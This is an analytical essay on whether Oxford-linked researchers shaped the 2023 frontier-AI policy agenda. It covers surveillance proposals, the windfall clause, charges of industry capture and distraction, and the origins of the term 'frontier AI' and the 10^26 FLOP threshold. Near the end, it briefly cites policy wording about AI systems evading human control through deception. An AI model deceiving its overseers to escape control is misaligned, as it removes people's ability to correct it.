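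Bostrom argued that general protection against dangerous discoveries would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To show what the policing might involve, he imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would search the recordings for suspicious behaviour and alert an officer, who could send the police. He estimated that at $140 per person a year this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He also thought a government might need to build such a system in advance, because a dangerous discovery could leave it only hours or days to react.

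Bostrom did not claim that the hypothesis was true or that the world should adopt these measures. He warned that they could help despots and leave political progress with a single point of failure. The surveillance proposal drew attention, and The Next Web (2019) called his list of possible remedies "terrifying", though it noted that he had not endorsed the hypothesis.

He also suggested starting with much smaller steps, such as background checks in some laboratories, stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few monitored providers. The 2023 executive order's rules on synthetic DNA resemble these steps, but the rules built on existing government guidance and may not have come from him.

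### A share for everyone

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked which goals would become more important to people of any political view if superintelligence were coming. They wanted AI to be safe, but also rapid progress, protection for any AI systems that might be able to suffer, and a way to impose drastic controls if these were needed to prevent a catastrophe.

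Two of their principles concern wealth. Universal benefit means that everyone exposed to the risk should receive some of the gains. Their example was a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but could still die if it goes wrong. "Epsilon-magnanimity" means spending at least a tiny part of an enormous fortune on aims that face little objection apart from their cost, even if few people care about them. With the population of 2018, giving every person $40,000 a year from 5 per cent of world output would require an economy of about $6 quadrillion, roughly 75 times the output of 2017 at market exchange rates.

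Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that turning these principles into policies would take further work. The windfall clause, which Dafoe and Flynn also helped write, is the closest the group came to a concrete scheme for universal benefit.

### Why testing and reporting went through instead

Governments rarely explain why they pass over a proposal, so the reasons have to be inferred by comparing cases. The table compares the measures governments adopted with those they left out, on four possible obstacles. It omits the principles on superintelligence, which contained no specific measure.

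| Proposal | Early cost to AI companies | Needed agreement between states | Had a ready home in government | Known sponsor in government in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting | Moderate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Windfall clause | Very low | No | None needed | No |
| Regulatory markets | Moderate | No | No | No |
| Certifying countries | Uncertain | Yes | No | No |
| Extreme policing and global governance | Uncertain | Yes | No | No |

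Cost to companies explains little about which proposals governments left out. The windfall clause would have cost companies almost nothing for years, while testing takes staff and money from the start. The need for agreement between states better explains why certification and global governance failed, but it does not apply to the windfall clause or regulatory markets, since a single country could try either.

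Having an existing government body that could carry out a proposal seems to have mattered more. American officials could demand reports under the Defense Production Act, and Britain's technology department already had a taskforce that could test models. Regulatory markets would have needed an office to license private regulators and separate staff to measure their results. But governments can create new bodies when they want to, as Sunak did in 2023, so this obstacle may partly reflect a lack of interest.

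The lack of a sponsor could explain all four failures, and California offers a rough test of that explanation. State senator Jerry McNerney, the author of SB 813, persisted with the bill, an outside group pressed for it, and it passed on the second attempt. But other things changed too. Fathom's co-founder had told Axios that the new version would alter the legal protection on offer, and interest in outside audits of AI had grown considerably by 2026. Technology trade associations still opposed the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, so it did not pass simply because companies had stopped objecting.

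Governments probably left out the windfall clause for simpler reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote it for companies, and a government that wanted a share of AI profits could tax them. The clause also dealt with unemployment and inequality that might arise in the future, while ministers in 2023 were worried about weapons and cyberattacks. GovAI itself now treats unemployment and inequality as secondary to security threats.

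These omissions count against the view that the Oxford network dictated the 2023 agenda. Matheny and Buchanan both commented on Bostrom's paper before publication and later held senior posts in Biden's White House, but the administration adopted nothing like his larger remedies. Governments chose measures that fitted their existing powers and worries.

The researchers also left out some proposals themselves. O'Keefe and Leung helped write both the windfall clause and the July paper, but the July paper's three building blocks did not include profit sharing. By the time ministers were looking for ideas, the group was already putting forward the ones a government could most easily use.

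## Charges of industry capture and of distraction from present harms

Testing and reporting were easy for governments to adopt and acceptable to the largest AI companies. Some critics concluded that the companies, and a donor close to them, had shaped the rules to suit themselves. Some, often the same people, complained that talk of catastrophe had drawn attention and money away from people AI was already harming. The two charges need separate treatment because either could be true without the other. A company can capture a regulator that works only on bias, and researchers with no money at stake can still persuade a minister to neglect bias.

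### The case that industry wrote its own rules

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Capture can happen without bribery when policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek advice from experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. The July 2023 paper closely fits this description. A third of its authors had posts at AI companies, and the paper warned that reliance on industry expertise could lead to capture.

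Licensing attracted the most suspicion. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that only some companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench existing monopolies. A smaller rival to OpenAI might have to give up if it couldn't afford the compliance department that OpenAI could hire.

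The other half of the charge concerns Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the work at GovAI, CSET, RAND and Horizon and had ties to two of the companies that would have needed licences. In 2016 Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, and the following year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. In 2021 Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic. By October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

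The strongest version of the charge is that one small group paid for the research, trained the congressional staff and advised the senators, while some of its members had money or relatives in the companies that stood to benefit, or sat on their boards.

### What reporters found in London and Washington

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the non-profit newsroom The Citizens published an investigation of four people connected with Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* brought the findings to a wider audience. Politico published its main investigation of Washington the same month. The table separates the money and appointments that reporters documented from critics' conclusions about motive.

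| Person | Documented tie | Suspicion | Reply or contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board | Two founders of DeepMind invested in his company, Entrepreneur First | DeepMind had a friend in government | He was on sabbatical from the company |
| Paul Christiano, advisory board | He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, a taskforce partner | He might favour OpenAI or his own organisation | The department did not say whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI |
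| Yoshua Bengio, advisory board | Google gave his research institute, Mila, $10 million in three grants from 2016 onwards | Google's money might influence him | He had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models |
| David Krueger, taskforce researcher | He received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism | Ministers had chosen one outlook and excluded others | Other staff worked on social harms |
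| Jason Matheny, head of RAND | He became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and RAND received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy | RAND's advice might favour Anthropic | RAND called him "financially disinterested" and said that funders could not influence its findings |
| Dustin Moskovitz, main donor to Open Philanthropy | He invested in Anthropic | His grants might protect his investment | He promised to give any returns to philanthropy |

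The documented ties are specific, and a government should have been ready to explain them. Christiano's is the most serious British case, because the taskforce he advised partnered with an organisation he had helped to found. Britain's technology department did not respond to Byline Times' questions about how its conflict-of-interest policy would work in practice. Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, had at least told a House of Lords committee that he was selling valuable investments.

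But The Citizens went further and claimed that these backgrounds made clear why the summit was about existential risk, which its evidence does not support. Google had little reason to want the pause that Bengio supported. Krueger's grants paid for research on a danger he may well have feared before anyone funded him. None of the four had created the taskforce alone, and the group's report does not identify a decision that any of them changed to help a company.

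A company could have influenced Sunak by a simpler route. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Sunak was asking someone whose company sold the technology how dangerous it was. Hassabis had worried about the subject for years and may have answered honestly, but this kind of dependence on industry expertise makes capture possible.

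In Washington, the sharpest complaints were about disclosure. Speaking to Politico about the Horizon fellows, David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the US Office of Congressional Ethics, called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows should not work at all on issues in which their funders had an interest.

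Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that the organization had not selected, trained or placed the fellows, and that its 2017 payment to OpenAI was a grant for safety work, not an investment. He also argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and help start-ups, which would not have to follow them. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said Congress needed outside fellows because it had too few technical staff of its own, and that he looked forward to a time when it would no longer need them. Moskovitz later went beyond his promise about returns. In 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, he transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

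Donors with a stake in technology had paid for government staff before. Winters's *Playing Both Sides* (2022) described how a philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an investor in AI, indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. This precedent makes Horizon less unusual but does little to justify the practice.

The network became more open about its aims at the end of 2023. Two non-profits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, registered their first lobbyists and each spent nearly $100,000 in three months, according to *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (Bordelon, 2024). The Center for AI Policy wanted permits for high-risk systems and emergency powers to halt projects. Critics called the lobbying a smokescreen, but it was more transparent than paying for fellows, since lobbyists must register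 and report what they spend.

Senator Ted Cruz made the same accusation from the opposite political side in 2024. In a September letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he added that Matheny sat on Horizon's board and that Tasha McCauley, who worked at RAND, had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies"; its money came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife. In November 2024 he wrote to the US attorney general about European influence on American AI policy, and named GovAI as a British group that had not registered as a foreign agent.

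David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, made the broadest version of the claim. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. The critics who shared this suspicion of Open Philanthropy wanted different policies. Raji feared its influence would prevent rules on bias and privacy, whereas Cruz thought it had already produced too many rules.

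### What would count as capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as industry influence on policymakers that results in a policy against the public interest. By this definition, a law that companies helped to write is not capture if it serves the public interest. Most of the press reports documented possible influence without showing that it had produced a harmful policy.

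To find out how companies influence American policy, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, people at think tanks and grantmakers, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewees mentioned some channels much more often than others:

- **Agenda-setting (15 interviews):** companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider, for instance by publishing their own safety policies before anyone drafts a law.
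- **Advocacy (13):** lobbyists and executives meet officials at private meetings, dinners and briefings.
- **Academic capture (10):** companies fund university research or supply the computing power it needs, and so affect what researchers study.
- **Information management (9):** companies decide what to reveal. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

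Seven interviews also mentioned the social or intellectual status of technology executives, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

The frontier agenda fits the first of these channels well. Anthropic's safety policy and the White House promises of 2023 both gave legislators a starting point that companies had already accepted. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, suggested that a large company might want its own practices written into law because it would pay little more to comply, while its competitors would have to catch up.

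Even so, most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Their main fear, unlike Raji's, was that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews dealt with attempts to use regulation against competitors. A think tank economist said the old argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps small firms out.

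The study has awkward ties to the people under suspicion. Wei was a fellow at RAND, the work took place in the RAND centre that Jeff Alstott directed, and the acknowledgements thank Markus Anderljung of GovAI. These ties do not make the findings wrong, and the findings are unflattering to industry. But the study cannot settle whether RAND or its donors had too much influence, because it covered only companies. Its definition of capture excludes a foundation that shapes policy because it fears catastrophe, unless the foundation aims to benefit industry.

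Such a foundation can still have too much power. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that an AI regulator would face pressure from schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies as well as from AI developers. Philanthropists are another source of such pressure. Saying that a few donors with strong convictions had more influence than most citizens may be more accurate than calling philanthropists a front for industry.

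### How the companies lobbied once bills existed

If the large developers had wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, they should have supported strict bills. Mostly they did the opposite.

Altman had asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which did not require a licence. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a state law could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, but Elon Musk, who owned the competing developer xAI, supported it.

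Anthropic's position was in between. In July 2024 it asked legislators to change the bill, including by removing the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. After legislators accepted some of these requests, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic's intervention helped to weaken the bill and may have helped it reach the governor's desk.

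The companies disagreed again over SB 53, the milder law of 2025. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had already signed up to federal or European ones. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. OpenAI had also asked the Trump administration in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws, while Amodei publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them.

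Anthropic's support for SB 53 proves little about its motives, because the law mainly required things that the company already did. But the law is a poor way to exclude start-ups, since its heavier duties apply only to developers with large revenues. Anthropic had not wanted licences even in 2023. Politico noted that its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June of that year that licensing "looks like picking winners". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Open Philanthropy promoted licensing for Anthropic's benefit.

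Altman's change of course is harder to judge. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred a federal licence to a state law, or it may have risked little by asking for a licence because Congress was unlikely to require one. Wei and colleagues reported that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Their interviewees also described attempts in Europe to weaken the AI Act by raising its compute thresholds and widening its exemption for open models.

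Most of the money supported lighter regulation. Industry employed 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. By the spring of 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a campaign against strict rules for frontier models, with help from Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Some researchers who urged caution about regulation also had conflicts of interest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a well-known call for "evidence-based" policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies. The July 2023 paper did list its authors' employers on the first page.

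According to Cooper (2026), AI companies have since set up well-funded political action committees, copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $245 million on the 2024 elections. One of the largest, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours light national rules over state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in early 2026.

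Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found a similar pattern in the press. They examined 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025, including the Bletchley summit, and identified 249 instances of corporate capture. The most common kind was "narrative capture", dominated by claims that regulation is red tape or stifles innovation. Counting what journalists noticed doesn't establish what changed a law. Still, together with the companies' record in California, the count suggests that the main danger was a weakening of the 2023 agenda. The best examples of what was lost are SB 1047's audits and its ban on unreasonably risky releases, although nobody has shown that Newsom vetoed the bill because of lobbying.

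### The case that catastrophe crowded out present harms

The distraction charge predates the July paper. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected. Their statement, quoted in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023), called the institute "longtermist", meaning that it gives great weight to the distant future, and linked it to dreams of space colonies and trillions of digital people. They wanted regulators to address what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

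A June editorial in the journal Nature similarly urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

By October, more than 100 organisations and individuals had made the same complaint in an open letter to Sunak about the Bletchley summit. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union federations representing tens of millions of workers. They objected that the summit was a closed event about remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Cantwell-Corn (2023) quotes the letter at length in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories' examples of present harms were an algorithm that fires a worker, a lender that profiles an applicant by postcode, and police who use discredited software to predict crime. They argued that solving such problems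 would lay the foundations for managing future risks. When the summit opened, ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, demanded that Britain stop using mass surveillance systems.

Critics objected partly to who took part in the summit. Amba Kak, the head of the AI Now Institute, was one of only three civil society representatives at the summit table, according to the institute. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she warned that a handful of companies were tightening their hold on the economy and social institutions, but she also praised the commitments to test models before release. Critics of the summit did not necessarily object to the frontier measures, and testing before release could reveal discrimination as well as a model's ability to help with weapons.

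Ministers replied in a statement to Parliament that the government had consulted hundreds of British stakeholders before the summit (Parallel Parliament, 2023). This reply addresses the complaint about consultation better than the complaint about the agenda, which ministers had deliberately limited to misuse and loss of control.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, gave the clearest account of how distraction might work. Congress focuses on technology only briefly, he told Politico, so "we get one shot". If legislators used it on extinction, they would have no chance left to address bias. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time, which is true but doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's concern about legislators.

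### What the experiments tested

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the charge in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

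Reading about existential risk raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose slightly, by 0.18. Participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

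One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

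Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion from the campaigners' side. They argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. If so, existential risk is unlikely to draw much public sympathy away from those issues.

These findings are good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias. They are much weaker evidence about governments. A participant can give two dangers a high score, but a minister who gives one team £100 million cannot spend the same money on another, and a summit has only so many sessions. Hoes and Gilardi also measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, whereas the critics were worried about months of news coverage and lobbying. A test of the critics' complaint would compare budgets, staff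 and parliamentary time for each kind of harm before and after the spring of 2023.

### A disbanded board and a broad executive order

The closest thing to such evidence in Britain is the closure of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's advisory board. The government set up the centre in 2018, and its eight-member board advised on how public bodies used data and algorithms, for instance to predict welfare fraud. Ministers closed the board without a public announcement in September 2023, as they prepared for Bletchley, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*.

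Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair, said nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand. Another member contrasted the board's work on tools already in use with the taskforce's interest in generative AI and national security. The technology department replied that the members had served fixed terms and that it would now consult a wider pool of experts. The new arrangement was less independent, because board members had gone through the public appointments process and kept minutes, while officials could choose whom to consult from the pool.

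The centre had been losing ministers' support for years before they took up existential risk. A former senior official told The Record that ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing", and by then the centre had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. Central government had made little use of the centre's standard for disclosing algorithms. The timing of the board's closure fits the distraction theory, and the new focus on existential risk may have made the board easier to close, but no published document shows that it was the reason.

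American policy gives less support to the charge of distraction. On 1 November 2023, during the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London urging attention to near-term risks. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) noted the speech alongside similar concerns from civil society. President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the speech, set reporting duties for frontier models but also had sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The European Union likewise put its rules for the largest models in the same Act as limits on biometric surveillance and on AI in hiring. The critics' complaint fits Britain best, because it organised its summit and its new institute around frontier risks and passed no general AI law.

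## How much of the 2023 agenda can be credited to Oxford

In September 2023 British officials defined frontier AI in GovAI's words, but shared wording is not enough to credit Oxford with the policy. At least one official had probably read the group's work. However, a government can borrow a definition for a policy it has already chosen, and Sunak had announced his summit three months earlier.

### How to test a claim of influence

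The political scientist Peter Haas described the work involved in a 1992 article on experts in international politics. A researcher identifies a group's members and their beliefs, traces how they reached the people making decisions, looks for plausible outcomes that their influence ruled out, and considers other explanations. For the 2023 agenda, that comes to four questions:

- Did the idea appear in Oxford's work before officials took it up?
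- Does a document, meeting or appointment connect the two?
- Could officials have got the idea somewhere else?
- What would they have done without the Oxford group?

Dates can help rule out a source but are less useful for confirming one. Even ruling one out is uncertain, because drafts may have circulated privately before publication. Connections are harder to find than dates. Anderljung and colleagues thanked 34 people for comments on the July paper, including Toner of CSET, Clark of Anthropic and Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. They did not list Matheny, Alstott or Buchanan, who had the best-documented roles in Washington.

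Tantum Collins, one of the paper's authors, is a possible link to the White House. He worked on AI and national security at its science office before taking up a fellowship at Harvard for the 2023–24 academic year, according to GovAI's *Tantum Collins*. He also handled AI at Biden's National Security Council, apparently after the science office, according to Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins*. GovAI's profile doesn't mention that job, so it probably began too late to affect the executive order of October 2023. Collins could have told former colleagues about the paper, but he could equally have told his co-authors what officials wanted.

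What would have happened without Oxford depends on how much of its work one removes. Without the July paper, Altman, Matheny and Alstott would still have made their proposals. Without FHI and GovAI from 2005 onwards, Matheny would have missed an early job, OpenAI might have hired different policy staff, and Open Philanthropy might have spent its money elsewhere. Nobody can say with much confidence what Congress would have heard in that case.

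### Why an idea catches on

John Kingdon, another political scientist, doubted that tracing an idea's origin was worthwhile, because every idea has an earlier source. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he asked instead why some ideas take hold. In his account, officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood changes, all largely independently. Occasionally the three come together in a brief "policy window", when anyone with a proposal ready can attach it to the problem of the moment.

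On Kingdon's account, ChatGPT helped open a policy window, and the Oxford researchers were among those with proposals ready. They would then deserve some credit for what governments did, but little for governments' decision to act. The account fits 2023 well, though a writer can find a policy window in almost any episode in hindsight.

Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share values and beliefs about causes, judge evidence in the same way and want similar policies. He expected officials to turn to such a network when a problem was technical and they were unsure what to do.

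Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, applied the idea to people who work on AI safety. They studied four activities that hold this community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They also described how money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, strengthened the community in 2022. They wrote that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to turn to it for solutions.

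They asked how the community forms and sustains itself, not whether a particular rule can be traced back to it. The community they describe is also much larger than Oxford, and includes GovAI's fellows and people who test models at companies in California. If all of them read and comment on each other's work, it is hard to say who deserves the credit.

In his earlier research on Mediterranean pollution, Haas found that countries where marine scientists had gained positions in government tended to support the strongest controls. If the Oxford group had been similarly decisive, the governments that hired its people should have adopted the strictest rules. Britain made a co-founder of GovAI chief technology officer of its institute, but passed no law. The European Union, where the group had fewer known ties to officials in 2023, passed the strictest rules. Anderljung later became a vice-chair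 of one of the groups that drafted the European code of practice, but the Act itself was already settled by then.

### Other explanations for 2023

Several other events could explain why governments acted or what they chose to do. Most of them are connected in some way to the Oxford group, so they are not fully independent explanations.

| Date | Event | What it might explain | Connection to the Oxford group |
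|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | Europe's legal duties for developers | None obvious |
| November 2022 and March 2023 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, then GPT-4 | Why ministers became interested when they did | Former Oxford researchers worked on policy at OpenAI |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause | Attention to extreme risks and to compute | The institute had funded FHI and GovAI |
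| May 2023 | Altman testifies to senators, and heads of three AI companies meet Sunak | Calls for licensing, and early access for British testers | Dafoe worked at DeepMind, and Leung and O'Keefe at OpenAI |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction | Britain's interest in a safety summit | Open Philanthropy funded both groups |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament votes for duties on developers of foundation models | The later European rules | None obvious |

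The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 best explain the timing. Oxford researchers had been writing about extreme risks from AI for well over a decade, and GovAI had published on policy for five years, but neither government had proposed special rules for the most capable models. Ministers and senators took up the subject within months of the two releases. Nothing the Oxford group published in that period could explain such a sudden change.

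The pause letter is also a rival source for the agenda's content. In it, the Future of Life Institute called for new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and a system of auditing and certification. Most of the July paper's building blocks had therefore appeared in a widely read letter more than three months earlier, though only in a few lines and with no explanation of how they would work.

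The statement on extinction, signed by Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei among others, called only for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, but the British government cited it eight days later when announcing its summit, which is a more direct connection to the summit than any Oxford paper has.

Lobbying by the companies helps explain the form of the early measures. Executives had direct access to Sunak and the White House, and both governments began with voluntary promises from the companies. But the companies' policy staff included former Oxford researchers, so some of this lobbying may have reflected Oxford's ideas.

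European legislators, the most independent comparison, voted for duties on developers of foundation models three weeks before the July paper came out, so politicians could clearly arrive at such rules without it. Anderljung and colleagues cited the Parliament's plan for an AI Office, a joint European and American roadmap for monitoring AI risks, and the British white paper as early government efforts to learn more about AI.

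### Who has claimed the credit

GovAI makes fairly modest claims about its influence. It says its 2018 agenda "helped define and shape" the field of AI governance, and that its researchers have provided "knowledge and assistance" to decision makers. In its general account of its work, it does not claim credit for a particular law or order. GovAI has a reason to advertise its successes because it needs donors and recruits. But it also depends on the trust of officials, who may not want their advisers to boast.

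Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, has played down its own influence, at least when criticised. For example, its spokesman denied that it had any role in choosing the Horizon fellows. A foundation has reason to stress its achievements to potential partners and minimise its power to reporters, so such statements are weak evidence either way, as are RAND's changing accounts of its part in the executive order.

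Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, barely mentioned Oxford in his account of the administration's AI policy. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he pointed out that the administration had published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and restricted chip exports before ChatGPT was released. He said the executive order made much of the blueprint's vision more concrete.

In a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan traced the White House's interest in compute to 2020. He credited a paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and other researchers who later founded Anthropic. The paper showed how predictably AI systems improve with more computing power. GPT-3 then convinced him and others who were about to join the administration. In the summer of 2020, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should pay less attention to data and more to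 compute.

When Heim, GovAI's main specialist on compute, explained the subject in ChinaTalk's *AI Compute 101*, the host framed the discussion around the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and compute, and credited Buchanan with popularising it.

Buchanan was defending his own record, and he disclosed that he advises Anthropic, whose founders wrote the paper he praised. His account is convincing on the chip controls, which his colleagues worked on in 2021 and 2022, but it explains less about the order's duties for developers. The blueprint recommended testing systems before deployment, but it mainly covered discrimination, privacy and people's rights, and it didn't require companies to report large training runs.

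In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Cruz accused RAND of having an "outsized role" in drafting the order. He wanted to discredit the order, so he had a motive to exaggerate.

### The term "frontier AI"

GovAI's definition passes the tests of timing and wording for September 2023. The origin of the term itself is less certain. Shevlane and colleagues defined it in May, and British officials were using it by 7 June. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They defined frontier models by comparison with the most advanced existing models, without mentioning danger. The definition Britain adopted for its summit is closer to theirs than to GovAI's.

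Biden's order used "dual-use foundation model" rather than "frontier AI". But in December 2024 an interviewer told Buchanan that the administration had embraced "frontier AI", according to CSIS. The term remained in use after Biden left office. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* used it for the models covered by President Trump's 2026 order.

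GovAI almost certainly supplied the September definition. People who had spent time at Oxford probably also helped to spread the term, mostly while working at DeepMind and OpenAI. The term probably had little effect on policy. The European Union regulates many of the same models under the name "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and its rules are stricter than Britain's.

### The figure of 10^26

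Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 FLOP only as an example. They cited two sources, one of them Epoch AI, for the cost of that much computing, but none for their choice of number.

Officials have said publicly what the order's threshold was for, but not where it came from. A senior official quoted by CIO Dive understood that it would not cover any system then on the market and was meant for the next generation. Heim and Koessler also read it as aimed at future models, and noted that no developer had officially reported a model above it by July 2024. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes two people who followed the debate, neither of whom said who had chosen the number. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that "general consensus" favoured measuring compute. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said the measure had emerged in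 "good faith" before the order.

The official's explanation makes a coincidence quite likely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, and the first power of ten above that is 10^26. That threshold also corresponds to a round sum of money. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, compared the two thresholds by asking how many companies had spent $100 million on a training run and how many had spent $10 million.

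The match is only weak evidence that the order's drafters followed the paper, as can be seen from an example with invented numbers. Suppose that, before looking at the figure, someone thinks it equally likely that the drafters followed the paper and that the drafters and the paper both relied on common estimates. Suppose also that the figures would match 40 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent of the time in the second. In 200 imaginary cases, 100 of each kind, there would be 40 matches from influence and 20 from common estimates. A match would therefore raise the probability of influence from one half to two thirds (40 of the 60 matches).

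That would be a modest gain, and it would be smaller if common estimates made the match more likely. If common estimates led to the same figure 35 per cent of the time, the probability of influence would be only 40 in 75, or 53 per cent.

An unusual phrase is much better evidence. Suppose the order had a 10 per cent chance of including the words about evading human control "through means of deception" if its drafters had used the paper, and a 0.5 per cent chance if they had not. If the odds that they used it were even before we saw the match, the match would raise the probability to about 95 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but the two phrases are so alike that a large ratio between the two chances is reasonable.

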